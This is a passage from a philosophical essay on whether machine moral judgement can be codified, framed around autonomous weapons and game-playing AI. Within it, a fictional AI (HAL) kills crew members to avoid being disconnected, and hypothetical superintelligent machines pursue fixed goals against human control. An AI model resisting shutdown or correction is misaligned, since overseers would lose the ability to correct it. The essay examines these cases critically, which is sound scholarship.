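Purves and colleagues base the second premise on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising AI research. Dreyfus disputed the assumption that formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour. He argued that no list of separate instructions would ever contain everything people know but cannot put into words, such as how far to stand from a stranger. Purves and colleagues take no firm position on what moral judgement requires instead of rules. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability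 to adjust one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they fit together, and they doubt that a programmed machine could have any of these.

### Law as something to automate

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks much of moral and legal life consists of people trying to make themselves follow rules, and that robots would be better at it because they do not get tired, biased or angry. On his account, the perceptual skills that people share with animals are what is hard to automate. Software could easily work out whether someone had paid the right tax, but had much more trouble recognising a signature on a cheque. Briggs's robot with the drinks cans had the same difficulty, since it applied a sound rule to mistaken facts.

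MacIntosh also points to the division of moral labour. Legislators write laws, judges interpret them and police officers make arrests, and a private has different responsibilities from a general. MacIntosh argues that a robot, like a person, would not need to master the whole of morality, but only to do one job at least as well as the fallible person who does it now. Its designers could take their time over difficult questions and have critics check their work, whereas a soldier may have only seconds to decide. MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. Giving them autonomous weapons that the government had programmed itself might spare more lives.

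The division of labour does not solve the problem at the checkpoint, because the person at the bottom of the hierarchy is the one who sees the bleeding child. MacIntosh partly concedes this. He distinguishes a "rote" conception of law, in which unambiguous rules are applied literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people keep arguing about what the rules should be and whether they fit a case. He accepts that if the deliberation conception is right, machines might take over only the simplest parts of law, such as parking enforcement. He adds that even on the rote conception, someone who understands the law knows that it is sometimes right to break it.

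The laws of war look more like the second kind. Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following them is much harder than it seems, because the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the situation as a whole. For example, what counts as "excessive" under the rule of proportionality may depend on anything from the weather to the state of the campaign.

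### What Go does to the second premise

A machine can learn a skill that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Strong Go players often cannot explain why a move is good. They say that a group of stones has good "shape", but nobody has turned such remarks into rules that would make a beginner play well. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for Go, and their programs stayed weak. AlphaGo then learned from examples and practice how to judge positions, and it beat Lee Sedol.

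The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses AlphaGo in this way, and charges Purves and colleagues with "an outdated picture of AI research". A network that learns chess learns to respond to the king's safety without storing any statement about it. People may hold much of their moral knowledge similarly, since someone who sees a man kicking a puppy recoils without deliberating. The essay suggests training a military network on battlefield recordings and simulations, after people have scored the possible actions as morally better or worse. The method comes from Noah Goodall's proposal for teaching driverless cars how to act in a crash.

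John Danaher, a legal philosopher, made much the same criticism and added a second way around the premise. If engineers could copy a human brain in software, the copy might judge as the original did without anyone having stated a principle. Danaher finds it plausible that moral judgement cannot be codified, but he is not certain. He also distrusts claims about what AI can never do, because they tend to be disproved.

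A defender of the objection could reply that a trained network still follows rules, because it is a program that does arithmetic step by step. This is true, but it changes what "codified" means. McDowell was writing about principles that people could state and then apply, and in that sense AlphaGo shows that the second premise is false. If any calculation counts as a codified rule, the second premise is true, but the first must then mean that no calculation could match a good person's judgements. Cases like the checkpoint do not show that. A network with billions of learned numbers might hold fire when it should, even if nobody could write down its rule in a form a soldier could use.

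In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues from a general limit on computation, the halting problem, that machines that infer their moral principles from examples cannot replicate human moral reasoning. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. But Turing's proof excludes only a method that works in every case. Software can often tell whether a particular program will stop, and a designer can always impose a time limit. As far as anyone knows, people have no method that works in every case either, so the proof gives no reason to rank a soldier's moral reasoning above a machine's.

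Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machine learning systems lack practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) because they generalise from examples, whereas practical wisdom is "neither rule-based nor generalization-based". They treat this as part of the definition of phronesis, which makes the claim hard to refute but leaves open whether a system without phronesis could reach the same verdicts as a person who has it.

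### Agreement and correctness

The comparison with Go is weakest in training. A game of Go ends with a winner, and the program learns from that result whatever anybody thinks of its moves. This is how AlphaGo could play move 37, which a professional thought was bad, and be right. A network trained on scored battlefield recordings has only the scores to learn from. If the people who gave them value a foreign farmer's life at half a compatriot's, the network will learn to score lives that way too. It will do very well on a test that uses more scores from the same people, because the test would count any improvement on their judgement as a mistake.

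Fixing this would require a way to find out which moral verdicts are correct. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* lists some of the questions that would have to be answered first, including whether moral judgements can be true at all and how people should resolve disputes about them. One possible answer makes agreement a better target than it sounds. If what is right is whatever people would agree on after enough reflection, a network that predicted their considered agreement would be predicting what is right. Even then, quick scores from a few paid reviewers would be a poor substitute for that agreement.

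This rejoinder weakens the reply from Go without reviving the original objection. It concerns the evidence a learner gets from people, who may be mistaken, and children learning right and wrong face the same problem. Some people raised among slave owners still concluded that slavery was wrong, so people must have some other way of correcting what they are taught.

### Railton on ethical learning

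Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that much of that correction comes from ordinary experience. He argues that children learn ethics much as they learn to talk, with little explicit instruction. They constantly predict what the people around them will do, and improve their picture of those people when the predictions fail. At nine months they can tell what someone is trying to achieve. By the end of the first year they have begun to distinguish deliberate acts from accidents, and in the second they will help a stranger with a failed task for no reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason, so they have learned more than just to agree with adults.

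Railton thinks that adults judge in a similar way, from a large stock of experience that they cannot fully put into words. For several years he polled his students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone intervenes, at the cost of one other man's life:

| Case | The intervention | Majority answer | Trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
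| Switch | Divert the trolley to a side track, where it kills one worker | Do it (about 80%) | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | Don't (about 75%) | Mostly lower |
| Loop | Divert the trolley to a track that leads back to the five, where hitting one large man stops it | Do it (about 80%) | Mostly unchanged |
| Beckon | Beckon to a large man so that he steps in front of the trolley and stops it | Don't (60–70%) | Mostly lower |
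| Wave | Wave the five off the track, although another man will see and step onto a spot where the trolley hits him | Do it (70–90%) | Mostly unchanged |

The students' judgements don't fit the explanation many philosophers reach for first, that pushing the man uses him as a means while the death in Switch is a side effect. Most students approve of Loop, which also works only because the trolley hits someone. Some psychologists think that people recoil from killing with their own muscles, but this does not explain Beckon, where a gesture lures a man to his death. The gesture alone can't be the problem, because a gesture does the same in Wave.

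Students' answers about trust sort the five cases the same way every year. Railton therefore suggests that students are partly asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He admits that classroom polls are not controlled experiments, and a stable pattern of answers is not necessarily a correct one. Still, philosophers have looked for a principle behind the original pair of cases since the 1970s without agreeing on one, while undergraduates produce the pattern in seconds. One would expect this of a skill that people learn but cannot codify.

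Railton would like machines to learn ethics by a similar route. They could watch people, predict what those people will do next, and work alongside them on shared tasks, such as getting cars out of a crowded car park. Unlike scores given to recordings, predictions can be checked against what people do, whatever reviewers think. Confidence tricksters also predict people well. Railton answers that manipulators can exploit a cooperative community but cannot build one. That answer helps less in war, where the family in the farmhouse cannot teach the drone crew anything by refusing to cooperate with it. A platoon may also cooperate well while treating the villagers on the other side as worthless, and Railton himself notes that infants come to prefer what is familiar, and later their own group.

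### A robot that learns reasons

A learner might learn better if people told it why an act was wrong, not just that it was wrong. Dargasz (2025) tests a design based on this idea in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A simulated robot has to deliver packages across a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into the river. Other people sometimes fall in from the shore, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out.

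The robot stores each reason as a *default rule*, which leads from a fact to an obligation unless a stronger rule overrides it. The philosopher John Horty developed the logic. Two rules matter here:

- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The robot starts with no rules. A "moral judge" watches it, and when the robot does wrong, the judge reports which obligation it neglected and which fact created that obligation. The robot adds this link between fact and obligation as a rule if it is new, and ranks the rule above those it had just acted on. If two rules conflict and the robot has not yet learned which ranks higher, it picks one at random to avoid standing still.

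To meet the obligation not to push anyone off, a neural network estimates how likely each step is to do so, and the software removes any step that scores above 0.8. The robot continues its delivery with the steps that remain. The obligation to rescue instead interrupts the delivery, and another network, trained only for rescues, steers the robot until nobody is in the water. The robot thus uses the ranked reasons to decide whether to go to a drowning person and optimisation to work out how to get there.

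In the main test, the judge taught the robot that rescuing someone outranks not pushing someone. This is a reasonable priority if nobody knows how long the person in the water can stay afloat. Over 1,000 runs, the robot delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which somebody fell in. The two obligations conflicted in 44 runs, and each time the robot pushed someone off the bridge. Dargasz compared the robot with a program trained on a single weighted reward. That program pushed nobody, because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there.

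The robot did worse when Dargasz started every run with a conflict and gave the person in the water a 30% chance of drowning at each step. It pushed someone off in 450 of 1,000 runs and made only 413 rescues. Its ranking ignores the odds, which Dargasz considers a limitation but also an advantage, because a trivial change in the odds cannot reverse the robot's priorities, whereas it might reverse those of the program trained on rewards. When she moved the place where people fell in, both systems failed at first, but the robot needed only a new rescue network, while the other program had to relearn everything.

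The 44 pushes fit McDowell's view that moral judgement cannot be fully reduced to rules. The obvious fix is to add a rule about how long the robot can wait, but that rule would have exceptions too. Horty's logic might help because it lets priorities change with the circumstances, but Dargasz gave her robot a fixed order of priorities.

The design also faces the problem of agreement. In the tests, the moral judge was itself a small set of rules. Dargasz wants people to take over the job, but warns that if they relied on public opinion, the system's legitimacy might rest only on popular approval. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot off with reasons that many ethical theories support. Reasons are better than scores for teaching the robot because outsiders can read them and argue with them. However, the robot accepts whatever reason the judge gives, with no ability to challenge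 it.

### Moral reasoning on a budget

The soldier at the checkpoint has perhaps four seconds, and some of what looks like a limit of rules may just be a shortage of time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as inference by an agent with limited time, information and computing power. The agent has to choose how much of the situation to represent, which they call *breadth*, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call *depth*. In their simplest model, the two must satisfy

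αb + βbH<sup>p</sup> ≤ B

Here b is the breadth, counted as the number of people or groups the agent considers plus the number of links between them. H is the depth and B is the total budget. The constant α is the amount of the budget used to represent one item, β is the amount used to follow it forward, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly that second amount grows with depth. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent that considers 10 items can look 11 steps ahead, while one that considers 30 can look only 3.

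*Moral regret* is the value that the agent loses by not choosing what an agent with unlimited resources would have chosen. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate it with a moderator on a social network that has two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" through whom the extremists' views reach the moderates. Sanctioning an account calms it at once but causes resentment, which spreads slowly. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well, and higher numbers are better:

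| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, and incurs a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who puts the connector in the same category as the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead she looks, because she has to treat all three alike. Samuel's draughts program can make the first kind of error whenever it stops searching just before a trap closes.

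Kanwal and colleagues then redescribe ethical theories as ways of using the budget, though they admit that these descriptions are caricatures. Utilitarians consider many people and simply add up the effects. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, consider a few people in depth. Rules save effort by removing options before the search begins, and virtues are trained habits that need no search. On this view, the crude rule at the checkpoint may be the best that anyone can do in four seconds, and a faster machine could use a more refined one.

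The theory does not show that moral judgement is a procedure, because it assumes a function that gives the true moral value of every outcome. If McDowell is right, nobody could write that function down. The theory also treats prohibitions as shortcuts for agents with limited budgets. An agent with an unlimited budget would have no use for a rule against shooting prisoners, and would shoot them whenever that outcome had the highest value. Nozick would have rejected this. Kanwal and colleagues rightly point out that a machine trained to imitate human verdicts may copy errors that people make only because they are short of time. But its designers would need the function the theory assumes, or some substitute for it, to identify those errors.

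### Following the law of war or only matching it

A weapon might comply with the law of war without understanding any of it. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Given those error rates, it is hard to insist on using the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, but they raise a second objection, about whether the weapon acts for the right reasons.

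Leaving motives aside, matching the right answers seems to be enough for the rule of distinction, since a civilian is just as safe if the weapon spares her without understanding why. Proportionality is harder because it has no agreed answers to match. Engineers could train a weapon to match the decisions of experienced commanders, but it would repeat their mistakes.

A system whose behaviour only matches the law may also drift away from it as it learns. The Gradient's essay discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a robot aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. In the essay's version, they have laid down their arms and are waving white flags. The robot may have failed to recognise the surrender, or it may have recognised it and attacked anyway because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and then opened fire. In the second case,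 the robot has learned something true about white flags that makes it worse at obeying the law. A soldier who follows the rule, rather than just copying how lawful soldiers have usually behaved, knows that soldiers who surrender are still protected even if another unit has faked a surrender.

The essay's remedy is "machine guilt", a mechanism that would make the robot revise what it has learned when people criticise it. Unless the mistake happened in a simulator, the criticism would come too late to save the men in the column. An engineer could instead make the ban on attacking surrendering soldiers a fixed limit, like those in Arkin's governor, so that no later experience could weaken it. But she would have to define surrender, and frightened soldiers will surrender in ways she has not thought of.

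## Does moral deliberation question the goal as well as the means?

An engineer who programs a robot with a fixed ban on attacking surrendering soldiers has decided that sparing them matters more than destroying their unit. The robot cannot evaluate that decision, just as a draughts program does not evaluate whether it should be trying to win. A soldier can question whether his orders are right and whether his side should be fighting at all. If moral deliberation has to include questions about the goal, it goes beyond optimisation.

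### Imperatives with and without an "if"

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative, or statement about what someone ought to do. A *hypothetical imperative* applies to a person because the action will get him what he wants, while a *categorical imperative* applies whatever he wants. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot illustrates the first kind with a traveller. We tell him that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, and we take it back if he turns out to be going somewhere else. But we don't take back the moral claim that a man should stop cheating his sister when he says he doesn't care about her.

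Advice about chess is hypothetical, meaning that it depends on the player's aim. "You should take the rook" is good advice to a player who wants to win, but not to a mother who is trying to lose to her six-year-old. Samuel found the same in draughts when he reversed a sign in his program, which changed its aim and turned good moves into bad ones.

Foot argued that Kant had not established that moral demands are categorical. They seem to be, and even philosophers who rejected most of his ethics thought he had established that much. She pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't apologise on learning that the member is resigning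 tomorrow. In chess, too, a bishop may not move like a knight even if the player has stopped caring about the game. But nobody thinks that such rules give everyone a reason to obey them.

So a defender of Kant has to show that moral rules do give everyone a reason to act, and Foot could find no good argument that they do. In her view, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes. A selfish man who ignores morality may achieve all his purposes, so he "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspected that morality feels inescapable mainly because adults teach it to children so strictly. Someone can feel that he has to do something when nothing compels him, just as he can feel that he is falling when he isn't.

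Foot did not think this would destroy morality. A charitable person wants other people to be well, and this gives her a reason to help them that has nothing to do with her reputation or her own pleasure. For years during the siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' devotion to their city kept the German army out. Foot thought people might defend morality in the same spirit, as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

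Her argument relies on a view that goes back to Hume, that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what to want. Everitt, Lea and Hutter apply this view to machines in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They say a highly intelligent AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals, and would not conclude that the goals were pointless.

The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck (1971), replying to an earlier version of Foot's paper, argued that logic is full of categorical imperatives. For example, someone who believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale should not deny that Moby Dick is a mammal, whatever he would like to be true. This suggests that some demands of reason don't depend on desires. But Beck still needs to show that the selfish man makes this kind of mistake, and the man's beliefs may be consistent.

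Foot later changed her mind, explaining in an essay quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot* that she had gone wrong because she "still held a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action". Her 1972 argument is still useful for testing the comparison with games. If it is right, "take the rook" and "don't shoot the man with his hands up" both depend on the agent's aims and differ only in which aim they serve. If Kant is right, every gunner who can reason is obliged to spare the man, even one with no interest in doing so. A system that only works out how to reach a given goal could obey that obligation if someone wrote it into the goal, but could not discover it.

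### Morality as a bargain between selfish players

Some philosophers have tried to show that players who start with nothing but their own interests would end up with moral rules. If they are right, moral reasoning grows out of the kind of reasoning used in games. Richard Braithwaite proposed this line of research in a 1954 lecture at Cambridge, published the next year as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. He used John Nash's mathematics of bargaining to work out a fair division between two people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he also conjectured that game theory might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. That hasn't happened, but David Gauthier built a whole moral theory this way in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

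The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an example that shows the problem Gauthier wanted to solve. Two gunners are defending a mountain pass. If both stay at their posts, they will stop the enemy but will probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy will capture them. If only one flees, he will escape unharmed while the other dies. In the table, higher numbers are better, and gunner 1's result comes first:

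| | Gunner 2 stays | Gunner 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner 1 stays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Gunner 1 flees | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Gunner 1 does better by fleeing whether gunner 2 stays (3 rather than 2) or flees (1 rather than 0). The same is true of gunner 2. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because if each does what is best for himself, both flee and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both stayed.

The gunners would therefore gain from an agreement, but many different agreements would benefit them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game theory and Ethics* (2004) describes one that uses two dice. If the total is 6 or less, gunner 1 flees and gunner 2 stays, and otherwise they do the reverse. Gunner 1 has a 5/12 chance of escaping, so his expected payoff is 5/12 × 3 = 1.25, and gunner 2's is 1.75. Both payoffs are higher than the 1 each would get without an agreement.

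Gauthier's rule for choosing among such deals is to make the largest *relative concession* as small as possible. A player's relative concession is the share of his possible gain that he gives up. The most gunner 1 could get without leaving gunner 2 worse off than 1 is 2.5, if they tossed a coin between both staying and gunner 1 alone fleeing. His possible gain is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and so is gunner 2's. If both stay, each gives up 0.5 of this, or a third. With the dice, gunner 1 gives up 1.25, or about 83%. Gauthier's rule therefore favours both staying, which gives each gunner 2 and is also the fair result, although neither was trying to be fair.

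Even after they agree to stay, each gunner would do better by running when the enemy appears. Gauthier argued that rational people should choose how to deliberate, not just what to do each time. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people who will keep theirs, even when breaking them would pay more. If the gunners can tell which kind of person the other is, two constrained maximisers stay and get 2 each, while two ordinary maximisers flee and get 1 each. A selfish gunner therefore has a reason to become someone who keeps his word. That reason disappears if he is a poor judge of character, because he gets 0 whenever he stays beside someone who runs. With these numbers, more than half of the partners he trusts must stay for him to average more than 1.

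Most game theorists reply that choosing a way of deliberating is just another move in a larger game, so standard theory can already describe it. This supports the case for continuity, since an ordinary optimiser could then discover the value of keeping its word. Everitt and colleagues mention that an AI might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents' actions can depend on its goals. Other critics think it can be rational to turn oneself into someone who will act irrationally, but that staying at the gun is still irrational when the moment comes.

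Gauthier later gave up part of the derivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, in 2013 he stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximisers. He instead described people as rational cooperators, who look for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. He presented this as a different idea of rationality, not an extra motive. But if rationality includes a willingness to cooperate, less of morality can be derived from the reasoning of an ordinary game player.

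A more serious objection is that people bargaining in their own interest have a reason to include someone only if she can contribute something or cause trouble if left out. This threatens to exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. The gunners' table contains no numbers for the soldiers coming up the pass, and the gunners' agreement to stay only makes them better at killing those soldiers. A contractarian can explain why two armies might agree to take prisoners, since each benefits when the other does. But the family in the farmhouse has nothing to offer a drone crew and no way to threaten it. Governments might agree to protect one another's civilians, but only if they already cared about their own civilians or needed something from them.

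The theory also has trouble with deals that benefit both sides. If a man with crushing debts sold himself into slavery to a rich man who wanted a servant, both might gain, but most people think it would be wrong. Gauthier's argument may explain why selfish people should keep many of their promises, but it doesn't show that morality consists of such promises. His bargainers also never have to ask whether their own interests are worth pursuing.

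### Deep Blue and HAL

A human chess player can have reasons from outside the game. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, imagines a grandmaster who secretly throws a game to save a life, to keep a promise, or to avoid humiliating someone he loves. We might blame him if he won instead. Nobody could blame Deep Blue for winning, because it could consider only chess.

Dennett does not mean that Deep Blue has no aims. He gives it, and not its designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, the credit for beating Kasparov in a game in 1996. While Kasparov was attacking its king, it calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, which Hsu would never have dared to do. On Dennett's view, it even had simple versions of beliefs and desires. But cheating was unthinkable for it, so it deserves no praise for playing fair. (The computer scientist Drew McDermott has a related argument that moral decisions require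 the possibility of temptation.)

To throw a game for a good reason, Deep Blue would need to perceive the world outside the board, divide its time among many projects, and notice its own bad habits of thought. Adding "save lives" to its evaluation function would not be enough. Noticing those habits requires *higher-order* states, which are beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't has a higher-order desire. Dennett thinks nobody can be morally responsible without such states. Deep Blue avoided searching the same branch twice, but its designers had built this in, and it could not examine or criticise how it evaluated positions.

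Dennett's example of a machine that could question its goal is HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL notices when something is new to it, and complains that it can't get rid of a suspicion about the mission. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it starts killing the crew, perhaps because it believes the mission would be in danger without it.

If he had to defend HAL in court, Dennett would plead something like self-defence. He asks what a person would do if she believed that the mission she had devoted her life to mattered more than anything else. The question is fair, but it also shows that higher-order states aren't enough. HAL has doubts about the mission and monitors its own thoughts, yet it never seriously considers giving up the mission to save the crew. A fanatic, too, may know his own mind very well and still not question his cause.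 Deep Blue lacks a wider view of the world and the ability to examine its own aims, but a machine with both could still treat its main goal as beyond question.

### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

Philosophers have debated this most directly when discussing the risk that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In the usual example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

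Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this argument mixes up two kinds of intelligence. *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at reaching a given goal. *General intelligence*, as humans have it, also includes the ability to step outside a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also feel obliged to stop because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that such a machine could also reflect on its goals.

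Müller and Cannon give the example of an improved AlphaGo. On the usual account of the danger from AI, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it could never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to draw the line there.

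Their comparison of a foot soldier with a general works less well. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general questions more than the soldier, but she only gives up one goal for another, as a chess player gives up a queen to get a checkmate. She never asks whether her side ought to win the war. The adult who stops playing chess is a better example, because her reason for stopping may have nothing to do with the game.

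Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could reflect on its final goal and still keep it. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better, and while it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips. It therefore compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more.

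Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and any paperclips it came across, but offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so would produce the most paperclips. Gauthier's gunner has the same sort of reason for becoming a man of his word.

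Häggström answers the charge that some thoughts are arbitrarily out of reach by saying that the machine could understand the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility" without accepting it. Intelligence also involves rejecting false sentences, such as "the moon is made of green cheese". If "utility" means the number of Go games won, the sentence about killing is false, other things being equal. This argument isn't enough, because people who say that killing everyone would be bad are not talking about Go. Häggström also considers other meanings, such as that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments. The machine could agree with this and still not care.

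The machine's intelligence would make it good only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but gives this some probability above zero. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the three conditions held.

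*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a good reason to expect intelligent beings to have many values rather than one, but not to expect them to correct those values. A fox's intelligence, for example, developed along with its interest in chickens, but does not lead it to consider the chickens' interests.

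Häggström is right that an agent able to reflect on its goal won't necessarily change it. But his mechanism depends on the agent having a single, definite final goal by which to judge the others, and he grants that it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. A woman who gives up a well-paid job to look after her father may have cared about money, her father and her independence without any fixed ranking, and worked out the ranking by making the choice rather than by calculating what served some deeper aim. Häggström suggests that this flexibility is a sign of confusion, and that the paperclip machine is rigid because its goal is clear. He compares the machine to an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. This comparison seems to favour Müller and Cannon, since few people think the addict reasons better than someone who can ask whether heroin is worth it.

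### Moor's prohibition

Moor thought that people should not let computers ask that question on their behalf. In his 1979 paper he considered three other limits on what computers may decide, and rejected them all:

- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But a computer might save many more lives than doctors who would like to make the decisions themselves.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans can make better. But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may be worth some loss of quality.
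- Computers should never make decisions that humans can't override. But if computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever someone took over, it might be better not to let anyone take over.

Moor thought computers should not decide people's basic goals and values, such as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking the truth, or the priorities among them. People judge everything else a computer does by these values, and by definition have no more basic values by which to judge a change in them. A computer that could change them might put computer welfare ahead of human welfare, or treat inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning. Moor thought computers would still have plenty to do, since people rarely change their basic values.

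The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that the prohibition is impossible to follow, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Moor's example of the car shows how this could happen. Software that chooses between 20 and 25 miles an hour outside a school has to weigh the passengers' time against the risk to children. If it does this a thousand times a day, it is in effect setting a priority between two basic values, even if nobody asked it to. The air-defence program did the same with the block of flats once its planners had settled on a value of 2.

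Moor could reply that the planners set the priority in that case and the program only applied it. That reply works when a person types in the number, but less well when a network learns its own trade-off from millions of examples, because then nobody chose the trade-off and few people could say what it is. A weaker version of the prohibition might still be defensible, requiring that people be able to find out what priorities a machine is following and change them.

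Some engineers are working on the second half of this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct an AI agent's goals so that the agent will accept a new goal from its developer. This takes special effort, as Häggström's argument implies, because an agent usually has a reason to protect the goal it has. But an agent built this way can accept a new goal without questioning the old one. It would switch from protecting a village to shelling it if its developer sent the update. Moor's prohibition conflicts with moral deliberation because the more reliably a machine leaves the choice of goals to people, the less it can refuse a goal that is wrong.

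### Optimising over moral theories

Someone who thinks all reasoning is optimisation could reply that a person who questions a goal is still optimising, but at a higher level, because she compares that goal with others by some standard and picks the one that does best. Like consequentialising, this reply changes the quantity to be maximised until it fits what people already do.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have worked out how this could go. Suppose an officer is unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, among others, have argued that she should choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

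EC(a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × C<sub>i</sub>(a)

Here a is an option, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability she gives to theory i, and C<sub>i</sub>(a) is how strongly she ought to choose a if theory i is true. The formula has the same structure as an ordinary expected value, but the uncertainty is about what matters rather than what will happen.

Take the version of the farmhouse case in which the launcher is about to fire on a town, and its gunner will give up only if his family dies. The officer gives a 60% probability to utilitarianism, which favours attacking the house, and 40% to a theory with a side constraint against it:

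| Option | If utilitarianism is true (60%) | If the constraint theory is true (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the house | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should hold fire, even though she thinks attacking is probably right. In this limited sense she has questioned the utilitarian goal, and a program could have done the calculation for her.

The same formula applies outside morality. A mother playing chess with her daughter might not be sure whether the girl would prefer to win or to have an honest game. She could give each aim a probability and choose her move accordingly. So uncertainty about the goal does not by itself separate moral deliberation from games, and a machine that could only weigh goals in this way would still be optimising.

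But the result depends on the officer's choice of −50. If she had written −5 instead, attacking would have scored 4 and she should have attacked. The answer changes at −15. Neither theory supplies the −50, because utilitarians measure well-being and defenders of side constraints don't. To put the two theories on one scale, she has to judge how bad breaking a constraint would be compared with failing to save lives, which is the moral question she began with.

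She may also doubt the formula. Some philosophers think a person should just act on the theory she finds most probable, which here would mean attacking the house. If she is unsure which of the two rules to follow, she could give each a probability and average again, but she would then need a reason to average there too. Unless she accepts some rule without questioning it, she will have to repeat this step forever.

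The AI Impacts essay on moral judgment raises a similar doubt about machines that learn what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. The essay objects that a machine could become certain of what people prefer and still need to ask whether giving it to them would be right, since people can share cruel preferences. In chess, if the aim is to win, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, and there is nothing further to ask. The essay leaves open whether assigning a probability to each possible goal can capture the doubt people express when they ask whether something is really good.

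People have no better answer about what justifies their highest goals, and their justifications always stop somewhere. Kant thought that reason supplies the standard. In 1972, Foot thought that people ultimately rely on what they care about, and that this is good enough. Neither view has won general agreement.

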